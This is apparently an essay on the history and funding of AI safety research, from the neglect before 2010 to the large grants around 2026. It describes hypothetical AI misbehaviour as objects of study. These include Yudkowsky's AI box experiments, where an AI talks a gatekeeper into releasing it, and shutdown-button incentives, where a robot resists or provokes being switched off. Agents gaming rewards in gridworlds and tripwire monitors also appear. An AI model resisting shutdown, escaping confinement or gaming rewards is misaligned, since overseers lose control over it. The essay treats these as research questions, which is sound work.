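| National Nanotechnology Initiative, 2005 | About $1.2 billion |
| The two centres for nanotechnology in society | $11.2 million ÷ 5 = $2.24 million |
| All organised work on AI risk, 2009 | About $787,000 |

The two centres received nearly three times as much money as everyone who worked on AI risk combined, although their funding was less than 0.2% of the nanotechnology budget. The real gap was wider, because this comparison leaves out other federal grants for social research on nanotechnology and a much larger sum for research into whether its particles were toxic.

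Social research of this kind usually gets its money from a small share of a large scientific programme's budget. The Human Genome Project set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. DARPA's programme to build an office assistant cost about $30 million a year and set aside no comparable share. A 3% share would have provided $900,000 a year, more than all the AI risk groups had in 2009, though the agency would probably have spent it on research into privacy and jobs.

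Even in nanotechnology, officials preferred to focus on dangers they could study. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported seeing no evidence that self-copying machines would be possible in the foreseeable future, and recommended research on the toxicity of very small particles. Five years later, the AAAI panel on the future of AI similarly directed attention away from the intelligence explosion and towards shorter-term problems.

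Terrorism then became a more urgent concern for governments. Letters containing anthrax, sent to American politicians and journalists soon after the attacks of September 2001, killed five people. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion to several billion dollars. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments. Private donors who worried about catastrophe also had respectable organisations to fund. Early in 2001 the media owner Ted Turner pledged $250 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

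These priorities were sensible on the evidence available, because anthrax had just killed people and nuclear weapons existed. A cautious official could still have spent a thousandth of the biodefence budget, or several million dollars a year, on AI. But someone would have had to propose it, and the official would have asked AI researchers whether it was worthwhile.

### Kurzweil, the press and the Rapture

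Most journalists who wrote about the Singularity wrote about Kurzweil. He had a record as an inventor, a best-selling book and specific predictions. Burden et al. report that he predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045 and that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress. He was optimistic that people would keep control of the machines, and he hoped to merge with them and live indefinitely. *Time* put the subject on its cover in February 2011 and told readers that 2045 would be the year man became immortal.

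The Singularity Institute encouraged the connection. It had founded the Singularity Summit with help from Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and it kept "Singularity" in its name. *SIAI* lists coverage of the summit in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *Time*, and says hundreds of thousands of people watched recordings of the talks. The blog's contributor expected this publicity to make unfamiliar ideas respectable enough for experts who feared social condemnation to work on them.

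The publicity probably helped the institute find donors, but it also associated AI risk with a different set of beliefs. Karnofsky went to the summits and got the impression that neither Kurzweil nor Thiel agreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on openness and strong institutions. A reader who knew the subject only from the press would have had no reason to think the institute expected a superintelligence to kill everyone unless somebody solved a hard technical problem first.

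Critics often compared belief in the Singularity to religion. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that Christ will take believers up to heaven. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* opened its June 2008 special report on the Singularity with an article called "Waiting for the Rapture". Martin Rees made the same comparison in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Burden et al. note that he was as doubtful about Kurzweil in the book as he was about Vinge.

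The comparison was fair to the extent that some enthusiasts did expect eternal life by a particular date. It has no bearing on whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist its owner, for example, doesn't depend on anyone living forever. But the comparison would have given a busy editor or programme officer a convenient reason to stop reading.

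Rees took the risk of catastrophe seriously but did not consider AI one of the more pressing dangers. He gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century, and bet publicly that by 2020 a single act of biological terror or error would cause a million casualties. His doubts about AI had more to do with the evidence for superintelligence than with any dislike of the subject of extinction.

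### Human extinction as a research topic

Few academics studied human extinction from any cause. Bostrom complained in his 2002 paper on existential risks that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on those risks. Ten years later he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and published a chart showing far fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles.

The chart illustrates the neglect well but is a poor measure of it. A search for "human extinction" misses papers on nuclear winter, asteroid impacts or pandemics that don't use the phrase. It also counts papers without regard to their size or usefulness. Biologists write many short papers on beetles because there are thousands of species to describe, whereas one good study of nuclear winter can change government policy. The figures show that extinction was not a recognised academic specialty, but they can't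 measure how much work on preventing it was missing.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested that the subject was neglected because it crosses disciplines, is speculative and depressing, and involves many grave risks from technologies people had only just begun to understand. He also pointed out that reducing existential risk is a global public good. A donor who pays to make extinction less likely helps everyone alive and all who might live later, but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

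Governments exist partly to pay for public goods, however, and they did pay to reduce one risk of extinction. In 1998, at the request of Congress, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. The search cost about $4 million a year, or five times what the AI risk groups had in 2009. Astronomers could estimate how many such asteroids existed, count those they had found and report the percentage. Nobody who worked on AI risk could offer a comparable measure of progress, and this probably mattered more to funders than a general reluctance to think about extinction.

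### How the groups made it harder

The Singularity Institute made the subject harder to fund, most of all by planning to build a Friendly AI itself. A foundation that only wanted somebody to study the danger would have been supporting a project to create a superintelligence, run by people who had never built a commercially successful AI program. Karnofsky made this point in a discussion under Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 post *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. An organisation can show fairly easily that it is the best group for a narrow task, such as analysing how to specify a safe goal, but one that proposes to manage the whole problem has to be impressive by the standards of all charities.

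The institute had little that would impress outsiders. Yudkowsky had no degree, and his main works had appeared on the institute's own website. By 2009 younger colleagues were trying to change this. *SIAI* lists ten papers and talks from that year, including Carl Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", which he presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy. But four of the ten were talks at the institute's own summit, and none of the papers went to a leading AI conference.

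The field's ties to transhumanism brought in its first donors and volunteers, and it could not easily have done without them. But those ties also led officials and academics to associate AI risk with frozen bodies and immortality. Yudkowsky knew how his ideas struck outsiders. He had written that people are enthusiastic about ideas one "shock level" above their own, but that ideas four levels above "can get you burned at the stake". He still addressed most of his early work to the few people already at the top of the scale.

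The institute also kept changing direction. It declared its first plan largely obsolete within weeks, cancelled Flare, its programming language, after two years, and later turned to essays on rationality. When Karnofsky asked in 2011 why it had so few achievements to show, the staff said they had done "a lot of changing paths". They said that Flare, for example, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. Willingness to change course is good in a researcher, but it left donors who had paid for Flare with nothing to show for their money.

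Finally, the institute was reluctant to publish some of what it knew. Karnofsky suggested that people with unusual insight into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that general knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous, because it might help someone else build an unfriendly one first. Their reason was coherent, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the institute was hiding important discoveries or had made none.

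The AI box experiments had the same weakness. Many people thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it sealed off and only talked to it. To test this, Yudkowsky played the AI in a typed conversation and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to let him out. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he succeeded against Nathan Russell in March 2002, David McFadzean that July and Carl Shulman in August 2005. The rules required the players to keep the conversation secret, so sceptics could learn that three people had given in, but not why, and could not check whether the same arguments would have worked on them. Three volunteers from Yudkowsky's own circles are also weak evidence about how a trained guard would behave.

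Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had few of these problems. Its director was a professional philosopher, its staff published in journals, and it did not plan to build anything. It still received no money specifically for AI safety before 2011.

### A funder who said no

Most funders who passed over AI risk never considered it, so they left no explanation. Karnofsky considered it over two years and published his reasons for passing over it. His most detailed assessments date from 2011 and 2012, just after the period of neglect, but the organisation he was judging had built almost all of its record before then.

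In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed such discussion off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give. In the comments, he explained that the arguments for existential risk charities bothered him because they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people. He preferred projects with short- or medium-term results, because failure would be visible and would force the people in charge to reconsider.

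Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward in return. Multiplying the reward by any probability you can honestly assign to the promise implies that you should hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

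Nick Beckstead, who commented under the post, thought the comparison was unfair. In a close American state, one vote has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody describes voting as a mugging. If a donation had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would reduce the overall risk by one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, even without counting future generations.

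Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities when he was confident in the figure. He would pay, for example, to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths. He had no idea what the figure was for the Singularity Institute. Beckstead had shown that the donation would be worthwhile if its chance of success was at least one in ten million, but the arguments Karnofsky had heard gave him no reason to believe it was that high.

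When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, they agreed that nobody should donate to them just because of a tiny chance that the money would help. He accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity, but wanted signs that this team could do something about it, such as patents, successful products or endorsements from well-known experts. The staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone who could rebut their ideas well and had found nobody. They accepted that a cautious outsider could reasonably wait for more evidence. They also had no immediate plans for more money, so even a favourable verdict would not have led to much new work at once.

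Three months later Karnofsky discussed the institute with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, a young physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the record of the conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before anyone had built the internet. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and that someone with a terminal disease looks for a cure even if the time is not ideal. He wanted the institute to develop practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly.

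Tallinn pictured the institute as people trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that their efforts would set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably would not apply to whatever researchers eventually built. Tallinn replied that human intelligence had already transformed the planet and wiped out many species as a side effect, so anyone who thought the work could not be useful had to prove it.

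Karnofsky (2012) published his final verdict on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, under the title *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and he thought that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money. He had three objections to its arguments:

- A superintelligence with a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted a comment that experts in cryptography still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.
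- The institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates the best action and carries it out. A tool, such as Google Maps, calculates the best action and shows it to the user, who decides what to do. Karnofsky thought an AGI that worked as a tool would be much safer, and could help people to study the problem.
- The future would probably not resemble the institute's scenario. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

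He admitted that he had no tight argument for the first of these figures. The objection about tools was the most original, but Tallinn had already found a weakness in it. He had pointed out in their 2011 emails that anybody could turn a tool into an agent by attaching a simple program that queried it for the best next step and then took that step. If the program queried it for messages to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, the tool would supply them.

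In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty lay in getting the calculation right, and that calling the result a tool did not make this much easier. A systems administrator added that when he wrote a program to answer a question at work, he would let it act on the answer once it was reliable, so that he no longer had to deal with it. This is good evidence that people would turn tools into agents, though it doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong to prefer tools while they remained tools.

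He was at least as critical of the organisation. It had produced an enormous amount of writing without answering his objections, and when its supporters failed to persuade people, they tended to blame those people's poor reasoning. He saw no evidence that its staff reasoned better than anyone else, and they seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of Friendly AI. The 2009 theft, which cost 22% of that year's budget, suggested to him a serious failure of hiring or supervision. He still thought that reducing the risk of extinction was a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it save their money in a fund until a better organisation appeared.

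Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, read a draft and wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. He added in the comments that when he took over he had phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He had handled most management problems by reading what experts recommended and doing it.

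Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and only donors' support kept it going until Muehlhauser arrived. A commenter who had watched several small charities grow thought the institute had been quite normal. In his experience, most such groups take years to adopt practices that seem obvious afterwards.

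The institute had a better defence of its handling of the theft than its critics expected. Yudkowsky wrote under the *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that the board had known donors would punish it for reporting the crime, and had reported it anyway. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. But no outside accountant had audited the institute's books. Muehlhauser said they were not yet in good enough order for an audit, and that fixing this would take more donations.

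Karnofsky's standards were reasonable for a donor who could choose among many charities, but some were hard for any group in this field to meet. He wanted endorsements from experts who did not read the institute's work, and commercial products from people who feared that such products would bring the danger closer. Tallinn compared the demand for products to insisting that a cure for a fatal disease also be useful for something else. By 2016, Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. He recalled that most supporters he had met agreed with many of his doubts and relied mainly on the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified support (Karnofsky 2016).

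### Could a better institute have raised the money?

Even if the Singularity Institute had avoided all these mistakes, with a narrow research plan, a respected scientist in charge, audited accounts and papers in good journals, it would still have faced officials who took their advice from sceptical AI researchers and had anthrax and nanotechnology to deal with. Others who mostly lacked the institute's faults also failed to bring money into AI safety. Joy was famous and had no connection with the institute, but his warning led to no programme of research on AI safety. Omohundro had an academic record in machine learning, and his paper led to none either. The Future of Humanity Institute had a university behind it, but public and academic grants paid it to study human enhancement.

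Private donors, by contrast, could decide to give without asking a committee. Thiel gave even though the institute looked odd. Karnofsky already accepted that AI was dangerous, but refused support because of the institute's arguments, record and management. A better organisation might well have persuaded people like him, but the amounts would have been modest. In 2010 GiveWell directed only about $1.5 million to all its recommended charities, so its support might have doubled the institute's income but could not have paid for a new academic field.

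Some of the institute's faults also came partly from its isolation. Universities offered almost no posts for such work, so the people doing it were bound to have unusual backgrounds, and they raised money from transhumanists because few others would listen. But they did not have to plan a superintelligence of their own, keep the AI box conversations secret, or go years without phoning their advisers.

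## What does the change after 2010 show about the causes?

In 2009 the groups that worked on AI risk had at most about $787,000 between them. In 2026 a single funder expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. This growth offers a way to test the explanations for the earlier neglect, because if an obstacle had been keeping money and people away, they should have arrived once it was gone. The difficulty is that several obstacles shrank within about five years:

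| Date | Change | Obstacle it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Jaan Tallinn becomes a donor | Dependence on Peter Thiel |
| 2009 to 2013 | Effective altruism takes shape and builds links with AI safety | Shortage of donors willing to pay for uncertain, distant benefits |
| 2012 | Neural networks start to beat other methods at recognising images | Belief that AI was making little progress |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrates on research | Its odd image and scattered projects |
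| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Lack of a full-length case by an established academic |
| January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gives $10 million | Distrust of outsiders, and lack of research grants |
| From 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes grants | Lack of a large, permanent funder |

### New donors and a new name

Tallinn took up AI safety before most AI researchers had changed their minds, so the arguments could already persuade a wealthy person with a technical background. But even with one more patron, the Singularity Institute's donations fell by 12% in 2011, from $756,002 to $664,211, according to ProPublica.

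Effective altruism seemed likely to bring AI safety more donors. Ough traces the movement partly to a 2009 meeting between Toby Ord, one of FHI's first researchers, and a graduate student, Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill). They talked for five hours about the duty to give, then founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate 10% of their earnings. Ord's research had led him to charities that treat neglected diseases in poor countries, not to AI. But people who count benefits to everyone equally have less reason to neglect a global public good such as AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* reports closer links between the movement and AI safety in 2013.

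The large sums came through Open Philanthropy. It grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* explains. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, had turned the Singularity Institute down in 2012. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, after most of the other changes in the table.

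The institute's new name had a modest effect at most. Donations rose by 32% in 2013, to $1,329,419, then fell by 7% the next year. They had risen faster in 2012, by 51%, when the institute still had its old name but Luke Muehlhauser was already improving its management. Better management may therefore have brought in a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Total revenue overstates the recovery because it includes about $700,000 from asset sales in 2012 and 2013, probably of the Singularity Summit and the Singularity name.

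### Machines that could see

The AAAI panel that Selman co-chaired saw no urgent need for action. In slides from about 2015, he tried to explain why a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their attitude. The main reason he gave was that, after more than 50 years, machine perception was starting to work.

The turning point came in 2012, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. A deep neural network, which passes an image through many layers of simple units and learns the strength of their connections from examples, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the best rival method.

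Better perception also made older techniques more useful, because a network could now supply part of the description of the world that planning and reasoning programs needed. Selman gave the example of RoboBrain, a project in which robots learned to recognise human activities from video, anticipated what people would do, and planned sequences of hundreds of actions.

Selman added that the core ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s, but that the networks had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work. He took their success as evidence for Hans Moravec's view that progress in AI depends largely on hardware. A researcher who accepted this had less reason to think that human-level AI required a theoretical breakthrough. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

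He did not claim that the remaining problems were easy. One slide quotes the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows that "it" means the table, but a program needs common sense to work that out. He saw no consensus among researchers about what to do, but he suggested building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them. Diana Gordon had published proofs of such behavioural limits in 2000, before the new interest in the idea.

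Selman was well placed to compare opinion before and after, but his slides give an insider's impression, not survey results. He describes one safeguard as "Friendly AI by design" and credits it to Stuart Russell, but does not list Yudkowsky or the other early writers among the reasons for the change.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, were slower to worry and all played down the danger at first. Russell began to speak publicly about it in 2013, but he came from an older tradition in AI and had raised the question in his textbook as early as 1995. Deep learning may have made more people listen to him without changing his views much.

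### The book, the famous readers and the conference

Other accounts give more credit to Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of his book *Superintelligence*. Ough emphasises its famous admirers. Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

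Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had already published most of the main arguments by 2008. A book by an eminent author was not enough by itself either, since no comparable growth followed *Catastrophe* (2004), in which the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger of AGI at some length. Posner's book also covered other catastrophes, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Bostrom's readers in 2014 were more receptive than Posner's had been.

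Ough links FHI's growing interest in AI to advances in machine learning and the end of the AI winter. This cannot fully explain Bostrom's book, because he began it in 2009, three years before the results that made deep learning famous. Those results could have helped the book succeed.

Many AI researchers first took a public position at the start of 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, held its first conference from 2 to 5 January in Puerto Rico, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Many leading researchers signed its open letter, which called for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Musk, who had attended the conference, then gave the institute $10 million for research.

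In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk gives the researchers' views as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". His explanation implies that expert opinion changed first and the money followed. But Musk had already praised Bostrom's book, and CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, described him as one of its advisers, so the researchers' letter may have given him a respectable occasion to act on a belief he already held.

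The Future of Life Institute used the gift to fund a call for research proposals and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy helped assess them and added $1,186,000, because it thought Musk's $6 million for this round would leave good proposals unfunded. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers was Dario Amodei, who had told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no danger to avert. In August the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams.

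The number of applicants is good evidence that a lack of grants had been holding research back. Hundreds of people applied within months for what Open Philanthropy described as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winning projects, so much of the work did not depend on the latest technique. Three projects aimed to have machines learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Russell and Andrew Ng had published algorithms for a closely related problem in 2000, so a funder could have supported some of this work ten years earlier.

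Money could also attract people who had little interest in safety. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that staff were more worried that researchers might describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety to get it funded. Many of the projects were small, with average budgets of about $60,000 a year, less than the staff expected one graduate student to cost. The grant holders reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy believed the programme had made the field more legitimate, but was unsure by how much.

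The same review describes how government money began to follow. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in a call for research proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence on public funders than it had thought. This fits the earlier pattern of officials relying on AI researchers to tell them what deserved support.

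### How much did the field grow?

AI Impacts estimated spending for the first years after the book. It counted the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence, plus part of the budgets of those that did so part-time. It assumed that each researcher at a company cost $300,000. In 2014, FHI and MIRI did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety.

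AI Impacts also assumed that the teams chosen in 2015 spent none of their grants that year. If so, neither Musk's gift nor Open Philanthropy's contribution explains why spending nearly doubled that year. MIRI accounted for 46% of the increase, according to its tax returns, and AI Impacts attributes most of the rest to researchers in industry. The new grants began to affect spending in 2016.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $111.2 million in grants by the main funders for 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. But in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its own commitments for that year at $168 million. This figure includes work on security and on building up the field, and some of the grants last several years. Using it instead of the lower figure would raise the total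 to about $216 million.

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025. Adding the other funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* brings the total to about $500 million. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to nearly $1.8 billion, though many are best guesses and some money may be counted twice.

| Year | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | At most $0.8 million | The Singularity Institute's receipts and a high guess for FHI |
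| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending |
| 2024 | $111 million to $216 million | Grants and commitments |
| 2025 | About $500 million | Grants and commitments |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion expected | Grants and commitments |

The later figures overstate how much research grew, because commitments can cover several years and salaries have risen. A researcher who moves from a charity to a company can cost ten times as much for the same work. The figures also leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

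The number of people grew more slowly than the money. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. The 2025 figure comes from a list of organisations, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley commented that the estimate missed many academics and counted 10 people in his group instead of about 18. A reader at another centre thought the estimate for his group was too high. Even so, 1,100 is more than 180 times the highest estimate for 2009.

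Part of the recent growth reflects larger overall giving rather than a change of mind about AI. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but so did its grants for biosecurity, from $30 million to $65 million. Its total giving rose by over 50% that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its staff do cite progress in AI as a reason for moving faster in 2026, including better programming agents and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue.

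AI safety's standing has changed as much as its budget. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a slower pace of development. In September, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, now head of OpenAI, said he agreed.

### What the order of events can settle

The order of events is not enough to isolate one cause, because each change made others more likely. Deep learning made AI researchers more willing to attend a conference about the dangers of AI. Their presence gave Musk a reason to donate, and the programme he funded gave Open Philanthropy something to support. The effects also took time to appear, so the rise in spending in 2015 could have come from the advances in deep learning in 2012, the book published in 2014, or both.

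Cases from before 2012 offer a little evidence, because some of the supposed causes were present then without deep learning. Bill Joy was famous, Thiel was rich, and Russell and Norvig's textbook mentioned Friendly AI in 2009, but none of them brought about much growth. Famous supporters, rich donors and respected academics had much more effect after 2012. This favours the view that visible progress in AI was necessary for growth, although it was not enough to persuade the researchers who had produced it.

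The growth after 2010 weakens the idea that human extinction was too depressing or too remote a subject to attract money. Preventing it was still a public good with uncertain benefits in 2015, just as it had been in 2005. These features may have made fundraising harder, but they did not make it impossible.

The change after 2010 also weakens the idea that the Singularity Institute's conduct was the main obstacle. The institute's reforms brought in modest sums, and most of the later money went to other organisations. In 2024 MIRI received $595,907 in donations, less than in 2010, while the field as a whole had at least 140 times as much money as in 2009. The institute's faults could still have damaged the subject's reputation. The growth after 2014 depended heavily on people with better credentials or more fame, as one would expect if AI researchers had distrusted the earlier messengers.

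Of the proposed causes, the change after 2010 most weakens the claim that researchers had nothing useful to do until a more powerful AI existed. Nobody had built an AGI by 2015, yet nearly 300 applicants proposed work on making AI safe and beneficial once funding became available.

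## How have participants, historians and critics judged the neglect?

People who look back on the period disagree about whether the neglect was a mistake. Some think humanity lost time it badly needed. Others think little useful work was possible before modern AI systems existed. A third group thinks AI researchers' habits kept them from considering the question properly. A fourth thinks the early field deserved suspicion and has since gained too much influence. Few of these people are neutral, because most helped build the field or have campaigned against it.

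### Lost time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the bleakest view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone makes a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives engineers no reliable way to choose the system's goals. They call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. If they are right, researchers and governments wasted the years when preparing would have been easiest, before any company was close to building such a machine.

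MIRI's later record makes it harder to judge how much the early neglect held back progress. By the late 2010s it had several million dollars a year, far more than Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2002. In 2020 it reported that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it announced that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on influencing policy and the public. An earlier start might only have led to the same disappointments sooner. But MIRI was one small group, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large field could have done.

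In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord of FHI puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in a million for an asteroid or comet. He complains that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its own technologies don't destroy it. He attributes the neglect partly to the problem of public goods, which is worse when most of the people who would benefit have not been born, and partly to people's habit of judging a danger by how easily they can recall an example.

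By Ord's figures, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids, yet in 2009 the groups working on AI risk had about a fifth of what NASA spent each year looking for asteroids. The comparison is a little unfair, because asteroids look so safe partly thanks to that search. A more serious weakness is that Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI is a personal judgement, whereas astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids.

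Stuart Russell thinks AI researchers made a deeper mistake than doing too little safety research. In *Human Compatible* he argues that they have always built machines to pursue objectives that people give them, and that this becomes dangerous once a machine is capable enough, because people can't state everything they care about. If he is right, each decade of work on such machines added to what researchers will have to redo.

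Russell also warns against trusting experts who call something impossible. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. But one example can't show how often experts make this mistake, and AI researchers in 2005 could have pointed out that the usual error in their own field had been to expect success too soon.

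### Was there anything to work on?

A kinder judgement is that researchers before 2010 could have achieved little even if they had tried. Yudkowsky considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete, which gives this view some support. But his biggest early error was to assume that a superintelligence would be moral, and Bostrom had disputed that in 1998. With more colleagues and a few referees, Yudkowsky might not have taken another four or five years to recognise the error.

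Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical. They think deep learning gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, which led to many more experiments. The table lists five kinds of later research they discuss, with an estimate of whether anyone could have done each with the tools of 2005.

| Later research | What it requires | Possible in 2005? |
|---|---|---|
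| Analysis of a shutdown button (2015) | Decision theory | Yes |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | A small simulated world and a program that learns | Yes, with simpler programs |
| Penalties for side effects | A measure of how much an agent changes its surroundings | Yes, in toy worlds |
| Debate between AI systems (2018) | Language models that can argue | Mostly on paper |
| Finding out what the parts of a neural network do | Large trained networks | Hardly |

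Work on the shutdown button shows how much researchers could do without a modern AI system. Soares and colleagues asked what value an AI should place on letting people switch it off, and found problems with every answer. Suppose a robot expects 10 points from finishing its task. It will resist being switched off if that earns only 2 points, but if it earns 12, the robot will try to get people to press the button.

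Giving the robot exactly 10 points for being switched off encourages recklessness, though it looks like the solution. A risky plan with an even chance of 20 points or none averages 10, the same as the safe plan. But if the robot can provoke people into switching it off whenever the risky plan fails, it gets 10 points instead of none. The risky plan is then worth (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15, so the robot takes the risk. Any mathematician who had read von Neumann could have worked on this problem decades earlier.

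*AI Safety Gridworlds* is a set of simple tests in which an agent moves around a small grid. They check, for example, whether the agent damages things on its way to a goal or earns its reward without doing the intended task. Some of the best learning programs of 2017 did badly on them, and the weaker programs of 2005 would probably have failed too.

Other work had to wait for more capable systems. Nobody could have had two AI systems debate a difficult question in 2005, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. Studying how a network represents a dog's head also requires a network that can recognise dogs. The defence that the work was premature therefore applies to some of the methods researchers now use on the most capable systems, but it doesn't explain why almost nobody worked on the rest.

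The small field also left its own arguments untested. Burden et al. summarise the case for AI risk up to 2014 in roughly three steps: AI will suddenly become able to dominate the world, almost any goal would then lead it to cause disaster, and only very careful design can prevent this. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, later found a gap in the second step. The share of possible AI designs that would be dangerous is weak evidence about which design people will choose. Similarly, most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements has them all closed, yet engineers reliably choose it.

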